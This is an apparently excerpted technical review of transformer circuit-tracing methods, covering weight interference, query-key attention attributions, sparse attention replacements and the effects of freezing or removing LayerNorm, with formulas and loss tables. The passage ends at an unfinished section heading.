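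Many of the largest of these weights join features that are never active together, so a table of the weights can't be read as a wiring diagram of the model, or even of its replacement. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. It arises because there are millions of features but only thousands of dimensions in the residual stream, so most pairs of directions overlap a little and some overlap a lot by accident. When they listed the largest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a substantial share connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

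One remedy is to reweight each connection by how the features behave on real text. Their target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$. The fraction is the source's average activation, counting mostly the tokens where the target is strongly active. If a weight of 0.5 joins two features that are never active together, its TWERA is zero. A weight of 0.1 gets a score of 0.4 if the source averages 4 when the target is active.

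TWERA gave the game feature a much more sensible list of connections. But its ranking depends heavily on which features activate together, and some connections with tiny weights rank at the top. It also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two never activate together, so TWERA removes the inhibitory connection between them.

#### Interference in a one-layer model

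These were signs of interference, but nobody had shown that a particular weight in a trained transformer was doing harm. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) showed this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a model small enough to measure directly. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation, so every virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, keeping the error term, and wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, for a total of 331 million virtual weights.

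They score each weight in two ways. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises on average when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the source's activation and $p_j$ the probability the model gives to token $j$. A large weight has little effect if its token is never plausible when the source is active. With $s = 1$, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.0002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.026, about 130 times as much.

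Their main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "IN" comes just before the final "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits promotes "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. Other paths outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

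Large weights aren't always misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and those weights were helpful. Some interference also remains among the more effective weights. For a feature active at the ends of French words, these still included both helpful and harmful weights.

A circuit can be hard to read from raw weights, as with one feature that is active on newlines in code. The newline token has only a weak positive weight to the feature. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but another input that arrives through attention nearly cancels them. The weights that have the most effect are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention supplies, at both newlines and spaces, a signal that the text is code, and the negative weights block that signal at the spaces.

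Across the whole model, the most effective weights were nearly all helpful, and in every group of connections the most effective weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The loss was about 3.38 nats per token before any weights were removed. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised it by only 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by just under 0.1.

That still leaves tens of millions of weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample, 48 per cent of the weights had positive average helpfulness, so even a filter that removed every useless or harmful weight would keep about half of them. But Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights, or about eight million, provide 90 per cent of the help. Their estimate ignores the effect of removing many weights at once.

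They conclude that better filtering won't make the circuit small in this basis. A different set of features might, for instance one in which a single feature for word endings replaces separate connections from thousands of tokens. Another option is to limit the virtual weights while training the dictionary, as sparsely connected CLTs do.

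## Tracing connections through attention

An attention head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices determine what information it moves from there. Elhage and colleagues called these two halves the query-key (QK) circuit and the output-value (OV) circuit. The attribution graphs described so far freeze attention patterns, so they include the OV circuit but leave out the QK circuit.

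### The output-value edge

With its pattern frozen, a head is a linear map from earlier positions to the current one. Suppose an earlier feature has activation $f$ and writes along $\mathbf{v}$, and a later feature at another position reads along $\mathbf{r}'$. If we ignore normalisation, head $h$ adds

$$f \times p^h \times \big(\mathbf{r}'^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h\, \mathbf{v}\big)$$

to the later feature's score, where $p^h$ is the attention weight from the later feature's position to the earlier one's. The last factor is the same for every prompt. The other two are not.

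For example, a plural feature at "secretaries" in "The secretaries near the cars" might have an activation of 4. If a head attends from "cars" to "secretaries" with a weight of 0.6 and the fixed factor is 0.5, the head adds 4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.2 to a plural-verb feature at "cars". A second head with a weight of 0.1 and a fixed factor of −1 would add −0.4, making the whole edge 0.8. If the first head's attention weight were 0.1 in another prompt, that head would add only 0.2, even with the same features and matrices.

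Ge and colleagues measured such edges for a GPT-2 Small feature that is active inside square brackets. In the template "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4", an opening-bracket feature contributed 104 per cent of the in-bracket feature's activation at the "1"s, 103 per cent at "2" and 314 per cent at "3". The shares exceed 100 per cent because other contributions are negative, mainly those of a closing-bracket feature. At "3", one bracket has already closed, so the closing-bracket feature's large negative contribution partly cancels the large positive one. On average, 84 per cent of the opening-bracket contribution came through a single attention head.

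### Query-key terms come in pairs

Before the softmax, a head's attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. Let $\mathbf{x}_q$ be the residual stream at the position doing the attending and $\mathbf{x}_k$ the stream at the position it might attend to. Both are sums of features. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ at the query position and feature $j$ has activation $g_j$ at the key position, multiplying out the dot product gives

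$$\frac{(W_Q\mathbf{x}_q)^{\top}(W_K\mathbf{x}_k)}{\sqrt{d}} = \sum_i \sum_j f_i\, g_j\, \frac{\mathbf{v}_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K \mathbf{v}_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The expansion is exact, and each term belongs to two features.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". Two kinds of pair raise the attention from the second "Mary" to "Sue". With invented numbers, they look like this:

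| Feature at the second "Mary" | Paired with "token after Mary" at "Sue" | Paired with "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0 | 2 |

The score is 5. An ordinary edge can't represent the 3 in the first cell. The "token after Mary" feature adds 3 if the current token is "Mary" and nothing if it is "Bob", so it has no independent effect that an arrow in a graph could represent. As with the products inside gated MLPs, crediting both features with the full 3 would count it twice. Unlike an ordinary edge, the pair also changes an attention weight, which then scales every OV edge that runs through that head between those two positions.

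The zeros off the diagonal also show that the head makes at least two comparisons at once. If it compared a single property of the query with a single property of the key, each cell would be a row number times a column number, and with 3 and 2 on the diagonal, the other cells could not be zero. Kamath and colleagues found more than two comparisons in the real example, including a general tendency to attend to names.

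Some terms involve only one feature. In the bracket example, Ge and colleagues found that the head attends to brackets whatever the current token is, mainly because a bias term interacts with bracket features at the key position. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates such effects by splitting each query and key into an average part and a token-specific part. The product of the average query and the token-specific key shows which tokens a head attends to regardless of the query, while the product of the two token-specific parts shows which pairs of tokens match. In one example text, a single feature pair interacted much more strongly than all the others.

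#### From scores to attention weights

The attention weight also depends on the scores at other positions. If "Sue" scores 5 and the only other candidate scores 3, the softmax gives "Sue" a weight of 0.88. If the other candidate also scored 5, the weight would drop to 0.5, even though the table above would stay the same. A term that adds the same amount at every key position has no effect, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms at every position, but they still have to search by hand for the ones that keep a head from attending elsewhere.

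Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their positions. The weight between two features then depends on how far apart their tokens are, and part of the attention score comes from positional information that isn't in the residual stream.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights alone, without any text, to estimate how much attention one SAE feature would give another. It computes the attention score between every two features in a dictionary, then applies a softmax over the features. It calls a feature a "query specialist" if, in some head, the feature's attention would be concentrated on a few others, and a "key hub" if it would receive a lot of attention from the features that attend to it most. But this softmax is over all the features in the dictionary, whereas in a real prompt it is over positions, each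 with a few dozen active features.

### What a frozen pattern leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". It does this by induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating what came next. In the original attribution graph, a strong edge runs directly from the "Sally" features to the output "Sally". The edge is correct, but it only shows that the model copied "Sally" from its earlier position. It doesn't explain the hard part, which is how the model chose that position.

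The same problem can make a relevant word look irrelevant. In the acronym example from the first section, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where heads attend.

A lookup experiment in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) shows how much a model's output can depend on information carried by attention. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct first answered a question about ownership with a name. It was then given a list of names and locker codes, and had to give the code for the name in its previous answer. Replacing the layer 4 residual stream at the name token with the one from a run with a different name changed the model's output in 72 cases.

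The next step was to undo the swap's effect on one part of the model at a time, in layers 20 to 27 at the answer position. Restoring the original attention weights while keeping the post-swap values brought back the original output in 71 of the 72 cases. Restoring only the values brought it back in 18. The name mattered almost entirely because it determined which line of the list the model read. A graph that froze those attention weights would miss nearly all of this effect, even if every OV edge were correct.

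### Adding the query-key step to the graph

Ge and colleagues proposed a two-step procedure in 2024. They first trace an output back through OV edges and transcoders, with the attention patterns fixed, which leaves a graph with only linear edges. They then pick the attention weights that matter to this graph, expand their scores into feature pairs, and trace each feature in those pairs back the same way. They can repeat the second step for the attention that produced those features.

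For the first step, they remove the error nodes and prune during the backward pass. When a node's attribution falls below a threshold, they stop the gradient there, so the node doesn't contribute to the attributions of earlier nodes. On 20 IOI prompts, this preserved more of the correct logit than pruning after the backward pass at every graph size they compared.

Their induction example is "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", a GPT-2 Small feature becomes active that raises the probability of "M". The circuit has three parts:

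- An early head attends to the previous token, using features that carry position information. At the first "M", it produces features that indicate that the previous token was "Web".
- At the second "Web", a later head's query contains a "Web" feature. It pairs with the "previous token was Web" features, so the head attends to the first "M".
- The head's OV circuit carries the "M" features forward. One of them supplies 35 per cent of the final feature's activation, and seven others supply another 33 per cent.

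This explains the attention as well as the copying, although the percentages come from adding up contributions, without intervening on the model. Ge and colleagues regard that as an advantage, since other parts of a model can compensate when someone ablates a node. But it also means the percentages don't measure how the model responds when one of these features changes.

#### Finding the heads behind an edge

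Kamath and colleagues apply the same expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku, where nobody had worked out beforehand which heads mattered. They first have to split each edge among heads, which is hard when two features are many layers apart. At each layer, information can pass through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream, so in a model with 12 heads per layer there are $13^5$, or about 370,000, possible paths across five layers.

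They solved this by putting features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. They considered three kinds of features: SAEs on attention outputs, SAEs on the residual stream, and multi-token transcoders, which predict an attention layer's output using mixtures of the model's own attention patterns. They chose residual-stream SAEs because with the other two, errors built up over the layers until error nodes dominated the graph. The drawback is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear.

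The share of an edge that passes through one head is its head loading:

$$f_s\, f_t\, p^h\, \big(\mathbf{v}_t^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h\, \mathbf{v}_s\big)$$

Here $s$ is the source feature and $t$ is the target. Unlike the OV formula above, this one uses the direction the target writes, $\mathbf{v}_t$, and multiplies by the target's activation. Kamath and colleagues leave out the encoder because an SAE's encoder only infers which features are active and isn't part of the model's computation.

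In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" forward attend to names in general, and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from the input to those heads' QK circuits, so the heads could still copy "Sally" if they attended to it. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

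They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that without this freezing, later heads compensate for the ones they changed.

#### Multiple choice

Another prompt asks when World War II ended and offers 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The original graph showed a direct edge from "B" to the answer "B", which again doesn't explain how the model chose. The QK terms show that the heads that copy the letter attend to option B because its tokens carry "correct answer" features. They attend to it more strongly when features at the end of the prompt indicate that a multiple-choice answer comes next. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and injected them into A or C, and the results supported this account.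 They could not fully explain how the model recognises 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

#### Yes or no

In some cases the attention head itself does the comparison. Haiku outputs "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. Kamath and colleagues traced "Yes" back to a "plausible properties of things" feature and "No" back to a "discordant statements" feature. Both received their input from similar features at "banana", so the source features didn't explain the difference.

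The yellow and red prompts differed in which heads carried the edges. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another does so when they don't. The pair of yellow and banana features raises the first group's attention scores and lowers the second's, while the pair of red and banana features does the opposite. On the yellow prompt, strengthening one red feature and weakening one yellow feature in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer to "No". The same heads seem to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A graph that summed over heads and froze their attention patterns would show features at "banana" leading to "Yes" on one prompt and "No" on the other, without showing why.

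These results come from a few prompts in one model, but the interventions make them stronger evidence than the attributions alone.

### Sparse replacements for attention

Instead of explaining the model's existing heads, one can try to break attention into smaller parts, as transcoders do for MLPs.

The first step was to train SAEs on attention outputs. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* and found three main families of features: long-range context, short-range context and induction. An attention output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so a feature's score also splits into one contribution per position. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* calls this direct feature attribution. For a feature that predicts "-" by induction, the method identified the earlier "-" that the head had copied. Like the OV edge, though, direct feature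 attribution takes the attention pattern as given.

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) also learns new attention patterns. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads, of which only a few are active at a time. Each head writes along a single direction. This is meant to address attention superposition, in which a model spreads one behaviour over several heads or uses one head for several behaviours. The learned heads included cleaner and more specific versions of known types, such as induction heads and successor heads, which continue sequences like days of the week.

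In February 2026, OpenMOSS announced "complete replacement models" in its software library *Llamascopium*. These models combine Lorsa with transcoders, so that both attention and MLPs have sparse features. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users build graphs of these features in a browser. Selecting a Lorsa node shows the query and key features that contribute most to its attention, individually and in pairs.

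The third approach, query-key transcoders, learns separate features for queries and keys. The transcoders learn to reproduce the attention pattern. *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* points out that training them to reconstruct the query and key vectors would waste capacity, because most of the variation in those vectors makes no practical difference to attention. For example, if the highest score is 5, raising another from −10 to −8 changes its attention weight only from about 0.0000003 to 0.000002.

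In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, combined query-key transcoders with transcoders for the values and the MLPs, to replace both parts of every layer in GPT-2. If query feature $i$ has activation $a_i^Q$ and writes $\mathbf{u}_i^Q$ into a head's query, and key feature $j$ likewise for the key, the head's reconstructed score is

$$\sum_i\sum_j a_i^Q\, a_j^K\, \frac{\mathbf{u}_i^Q \cdot \mathbf{u}_j^K}{8} + \text{terms with biases}$$

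The 8 is the square root of 64, the length of GPT-2's query vectors. About 10 to 20 query features and as many key features are active per token. With 15 of each, a score has 225 feature pairs, compared with 10,000 for a residual-stream SAE with 100 active features at each position. However, the pairs explain a reconstructed attention pattern, which may differ from GPT-2's own, and errors can accumulate when every part of every layer is replaced.

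| Method | Treatment of the attention pattern | Scale of the test |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs on attention outputs (Kissane and colleagues) | The model's own, taken as given | Several model families, up to 2 billion parameters; all heads in GPT-2 Small |
| Linear computation graphs (Ge and colleagues) | The model's own, expanded into feature pairs | Bracket, induction and IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small |
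| Query-key attributions and head loadings (Kamath and colleagues) | The model's own, expanded into feature pairs | A few prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Lorsa with transcoders (Neuronpedia) | Learned by the replacement, expanded into feature pairs | Qwen3-1.7B |
| Query-key, value and MLP transcoders (nuppal) | Learned by the replacement from query and key features | All layers of GPT-2 |

The third method has the best evidence for explaining one answer from a particular model, because Kamath and colleagues checked its explanations by intervening on the original model's attention. Lorsa and query-key transcoders could simplify the graphs, but their learned attention patterns can match the model's for different reasons. Transcoders for MLPs have the same risk.

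### Is a head or a single direction the right unit?

In presenting *HeadVis*, a tool for studying heads across a large body of text, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out that Lorsa, multi-token transcoders and SAEs on attention outputs share a weakness, because each of their features writes along only one direction. A head that can copy any token needs many directions, so these methods split it into separate features for copying "M", copying "-" and so on, even if the model has one general mechanism.

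A whole head can be too coarse a unit because it may do several different things. One early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends between the two tokens of a year such as 1776, between parts of long words, and from one line break to the previous one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits weight matrices into parts and finds that, in a small model, some parts of the value matrix do not belong to any particular head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for small groups of directions in which queries and keys match, which are larger units than a single direction but smaller than a head.

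A clear explanation of individual examples may not reveal the general rule. For the head that handles years, the feature pairs matched a "1" with the three digits after it, which suggested that the head works for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried all these years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a cut-off they could not have seen in the attributions.

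Another head tends to attend between places that don't belong together. Each of 185 test sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one city was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. The pattern was much harder to see in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", where an earlier head had copied Zambia features from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The connection between "Ivory" and "a" was visible in the query-key pairs but not in the tokens alone.

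## Freezing or removing normalisation

The edge formulas for MLPs and attention leave normalisation out or hold its scale constant. In the model, the scale depends on the whole residual stream, so changing one feature also changes how strongly all the others affect the next layer.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

For a vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $d$ entries, the two common kinds of normalisation are

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x} - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}}{r} \odot \gamma$$

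$$\mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, while Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm.

Most of this causes no trouble for circuits. The next operation is always a matrix $W$, sometimes with a bias $\mathbf{b}$, and it can absorb the learned vectors:

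$$W(\gamma \odot \mathbf{z} + \beta) + \mathbf{b} = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\mathbf{z} + \big(W\beta + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

Subtracting the mean is also a linear map, so it folds into $W$ in the same way. Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that both kinds of normalisation then reduce to dividing the vector by a single number.

The division in a normalisation layer cannot be folded into a weight matrix because it is not linear. When the layer's input doubles, the scale it divides by also doubles, so the output stays the same, whereas a matrix's output would double.

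### How one feature affects all the others

With every entry of $\gamma$ equal to 1 and $\epsilon$ equal to 0, RMSNorm divides the vector (3, 4) by a scale of $\sqrt{(9+16)/2} = 3.536$, giving (0.849, 1.131). If an earlier feature contributed (3, 0), removing it leaves (0, 4), so the scale falls to 2.828 and the output becomes (0, 1.414). The second entry of the output rises by 25 per cent, although the feature contributed nothing to the second entry of the input.

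Freezing the scale at 3.536 gives (0, 1.131), which leaves the second output unchanged at 1.131. The ordinary gradient includes the effect on that output but overestimates it, giving a rise of 0.407 when the true rise is 0.283.

In a real model, one feature is usually a much smaller part of the stream. If a feature is at right angles to the rest of the stream and supplies a share $p$ of the squared length, removing it multiplies everything else by $1/\sqrt{1-p}$. In the example, $p$ is 0.36. Removing a feature that supplies 1 per cent of the squared length increases everything else by only 0.5 per cent.

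But that 0.5 per cent applies to everything the next layer reads, and later layers normalise the same stream again. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that each component affects almost every later component through normalisation. With 100 active features at one layer and 100 at a later one, an exact graph could need 10,000 edges, most of them too weak to be meaningful.

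Normalisation can perform useful computation, so its effects may not all be noise. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* mentions a toy network that solves nonlinear classification problems with LayerNorm as its only nonlinearity.

### Freezing the scale

The usual solution is to freeze the scale at its value on the prompt, separately for each layer and position. The direct edge between two features at the same position is then the earlier feature's activation times the fixed dot product, as with transcoders, divided by the frozen scale $s$:

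$$\frac{f\,(\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{r}')}{s}$$

Dividing by a frozen scale of 1.5 reduces an edge from 0.6 to 0.4. The edges still add up to the later feature's score on this prompt. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues and the normalisation rule in RelP both freeze the scale in this way.

Freezing also affects the fixed weights between transcoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues train their transcoders on the MLP's input after LayerNorm, so a connection from an earlier feature passes through a LayerNorm. The fixed weight, a dot product, is the same on every prompt, but LayerNorm then divides it by a scale that depends on the prompt. Within one prompt, this has little effect on how a feature's direct inputs rank, because LayerNorm divides them all by the same number. But a comparison of the same edge on two prompts depends on both scales.

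A method that uses only the weights has no prompt from which to compute the normalisation scale. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* instead normalises each feature's direction by itself, as if nothing else were in the residual stream. Repeating the analysis without normalisation, on 128 attention heads from eight layers of Gemma-2-9B, gave qualitatively the same findings. This check doesn't compare either approximation with the scales that occur on real text.

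*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating large attributions as a shortlist to check by patching or ablation, partly because normalisation statistics can change after an intervention. This is sensible advice for a frozen graph because the checks help identify edges whose attributions are too large, but a shortlist made with frozen scales will still omit a feature that acts mainly through the scale.

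### Giving normalisation its own nodes

One could instead include normalisation in the graph. A researcher tried this on a three-layer transformer with 600,000 parameters that predicts legal Othello moves on a six-by-six board. Besides SAEs for attention and transcoders for the MLPs, the researcher trained a transcoder for each LayerNorm to predict the normalised vector from the original one. Edges run from the features that write to the residual stream to the LayerNorm features, and from those to the attention or MLP features.

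In the graph for the corner square A1, one LayerNorm feature is active on boards where A1 is a legal move. Its strongest inputs are features for two board patterns, one along each edge that meets at A1, and either pattern makes the move legal. The feature is easy to understand, but LayerNorm itself can't compute whether a move is legal, because it only subtracts a mean and rescales. Either the two pattern features already write in a shared direction, or the transcoder's nonlinearity combines them. The researcher made no strong claim that LayerNorm transcoders make sense, and left testing the circuits with patching to future work.

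Freezing normalisation seems the better default. It adds no nodes, and the edges add up correctly on the prompt. LayerNorm transcoders add two more dictionaries per layer, each with its own errors, and make every path longer. It is also unclear whether they capture the effect of the scale, because the scale depends on the entire vector, while a transcoder uses a few active features that each read one direction.

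### Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

Freezing changes only the calculation of the edges. A more drastic option is to change the model so that it no longer needs the division. Heimersheim did this with GPT-2 Small, replacing the scale of each LayerNorm with a fixed average $\bar\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x} - \mu}{\bar\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

If $\sigma$ is treated as a constant, the whole normalisation step folds into the next matrix. This approximation is plausible because $\sigma$ doesn't vary much from token to token, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens, where it is much larger.

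Removing normalisation by giving every token the same constant scale changes the model's output, unlike freezing the scale for an attribution graph, where each layer and position keeps its own scale from the prompt. When Heimersheim replaced all the scales at once, the model broke irreparably, and its loss either stayed far above 20 or became NaN.

The solution was to remove the layers gradually and let the model recover in between:

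1. Remove the normalisation before each MLP, starting with the first layer.
2. Remove it from the inputs to the queries and keys.
3. Remove it from the inputs to the values. Heimersheim treats these separately because they are more sensitive.
4. Remove the final normalisation before the logits.

Heimersheim initially used a separate, larger constant for the first position and the end-of-text tokens, and removed these exceptions last. The loss jumped after a removal, sometimes to about 20, but usually fell again within a few training steps. The whole procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one A100 graphics processor.

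The best version reached a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a control that received the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm. On The Pile, a more varied dataset, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. Heimersheim estimates that a 0.05 increase in loss is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters. That would be a large drop for a commercial product, but it matters less in a research model.

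#### Scaling up to GPT-2 XL

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. They keep the order of removal but make two changes. First, they recompute the average scale during training and fix it only when they remove the layer. In the two larger models they use a running average, because a single batch can be unrepresentative. Second, they add an auxiliary loss:

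$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma - \hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the scale at each position just before the final normalisation, and $\hat\sigma$ is its average over positions, excluding the first position and any end-of-text tokens. This loss trains the model to keep the scale similar across positions, so that a constant is a better substitute for it.

The schedule for GPT-2 Small removes one MLP normalisation every two steps from step 20, one query-key normalisation every two steps from step 44, and one value normalisation every three steps from step 68. The final normalisation is removed at step 104, and training continues to step 300. For GPT-2 XL, the schedule makes 145 removals between steps 50 and 722, and the released model comes from step 800. Each step uses about half a million tokens. The runs took 1.5 hours of GPU time for Small and 26 hours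 for XL.

The procedure is still fragile, and the loss sometimes spiked and never recovered. The most common failure was exploding gradients, usually while removing the value normalisations, and the two larger models needed a lot of tuning. A post by the same team, also called *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, attributes the instability to a mismatch between the constant and the model's actual scale at that moment. The team also started on Pythia models but ran out of time, so combining this method with the Pythia circuits of Marks and colleagues would require finishing that work first.

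#### What removal does to the loss

The table shows the average loss per token. "Control" means the same number of fine-tuning steps with LayerNorm left in place.

| Model | OpenWebText: control | OpenWebText: no LayerNorm | The Pile: control | The Pile: no LayerNorm | Filtered Pile: control | Filtered Pile: no LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.851 | 2.885 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
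| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.575 | 2.658 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 | 2.750 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.467 | 130.22 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

On OpenWebText, removing LayerNorm raises GPT-2 XL's cross-entropy loss by 0.025, which lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 2.5 per cent. Training for longer didn't close the gap. On The Pile, GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm has a loss 0.22 higher than the original, but fine-tuning alone accounts for 0.09 of that.

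The average loss of 130.22 on the unfiltered Pile comes from three sequences in a sample of 10,000. The median loss is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. In those three sequences, the fine-tuned model assigns almost no probability to a tab, a form feed or an unusual run of line breaks, and then predicts much of the following text badly. The loss on single tokens reaches the millions. OpenWebText doesn't contain these characters or combinations, so they were absent from the fine-tuning data. The filtered version of The Pile has a normal average because it leaves out sequences with tokens that OpenWebText lacks. Someone studying circuits for code, where tabs are common, should check the loss on their own prompts first.

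LayerNorm would have limited the damage by giving the final vector a fixed length before the logits are computed. Without that step, the logits can be arbitrarily large.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) explains why the final normalisation is a special case. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 2 and its only rival a logit of 1, so that its probability is 0.73. Without the final normalisation, doubling the length of the final vector doubles the logits to 4 and 2, which raises the probability to 0.88. Training therefore rewards longer vectors whenever the correct token already has the highest logit. The final normalisation removes this reward by making the logits independent of the vector's length.

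Their method fades out all the chosen layers together, using a gate $g$ that falls from 1 to 0 during training:

$$g\,\frac{\mathbf{x}}{r} \odot \gamma + (1 - g)\,c\,\mathbf{x} \odot \tilde\gamma$$

The constant $c$ makes the second term match the first as closely as possible when the fading starts, and $\tilde\gamma$ starts as a copy of $\gamma$. For GPT-2 they use the equivalent formula for LayerNorm. They also add a loss that keeps the length of the final vector near a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues instead use an average over the batch as the target, which can drift upwards along with the vectors.

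With every LayerNorm removed, this method gave slightly lower losses on OpenWebText than Baroni and colleagues' models for GPT-2 Small and Large, and slightly higher losses for Medium and XL. GPT-2 XL's loss on The Pile was 2.65 instead of 130. Keeping only the final LayerNorm reduced it to 2.53, and Kanavalau and colleagues found this version the most stable. It may also be more practical for circuits, because connections between features no longer pass through a normalisation layer, and only the last step to the logits does.

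All of these models are small by current standards. Baroni and colleagues narrowed their claim in the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, which they retitled *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

### What becomes easier to interpret

#### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution estimates how much a component adds to a token's logit by itself, without going through later components. It takes the vector $\mathbf{c}$ that the component added to the stream, divides it by the recorded scale of the final normalisation, and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$. The true direct effect comes from recomputing the scale without the component:

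$$\mathrm{DE}(\mathbf{c}) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x}) - W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{c})$$

Suppose a token's logit is the second output in the example with (3, 4). Direct logit attribution gives the contribution (3, 0) a score of 0, but its true direct effect is 1.131 − 1.414 = −0.283.

Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with a frozen scale to the true effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average error was 49 per cent of the average size of the true effect. It was 58 per cent in the fine-tuned control and exactly zero in the model without LayerNorm, because the two calculations are algebraically identical without the division. The 49 per cent figure is more informative because the frozen-scale method is so widely used.

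The error is probably smaller for the difference between two tokens' logits, which circuit studies often use, than for the single logit that Baroni and colleagues measured. A change in the final scale multiplies all logits by the same factor, apart from a constant bias. If two logits are 30 and 26, a change of 1 per cent moves the first by 0.3 but the difference by only 0.04. The typical error for a single SAE feature is unknown, because Baroni and colleagues tested whole heads.

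#### Attribution patching

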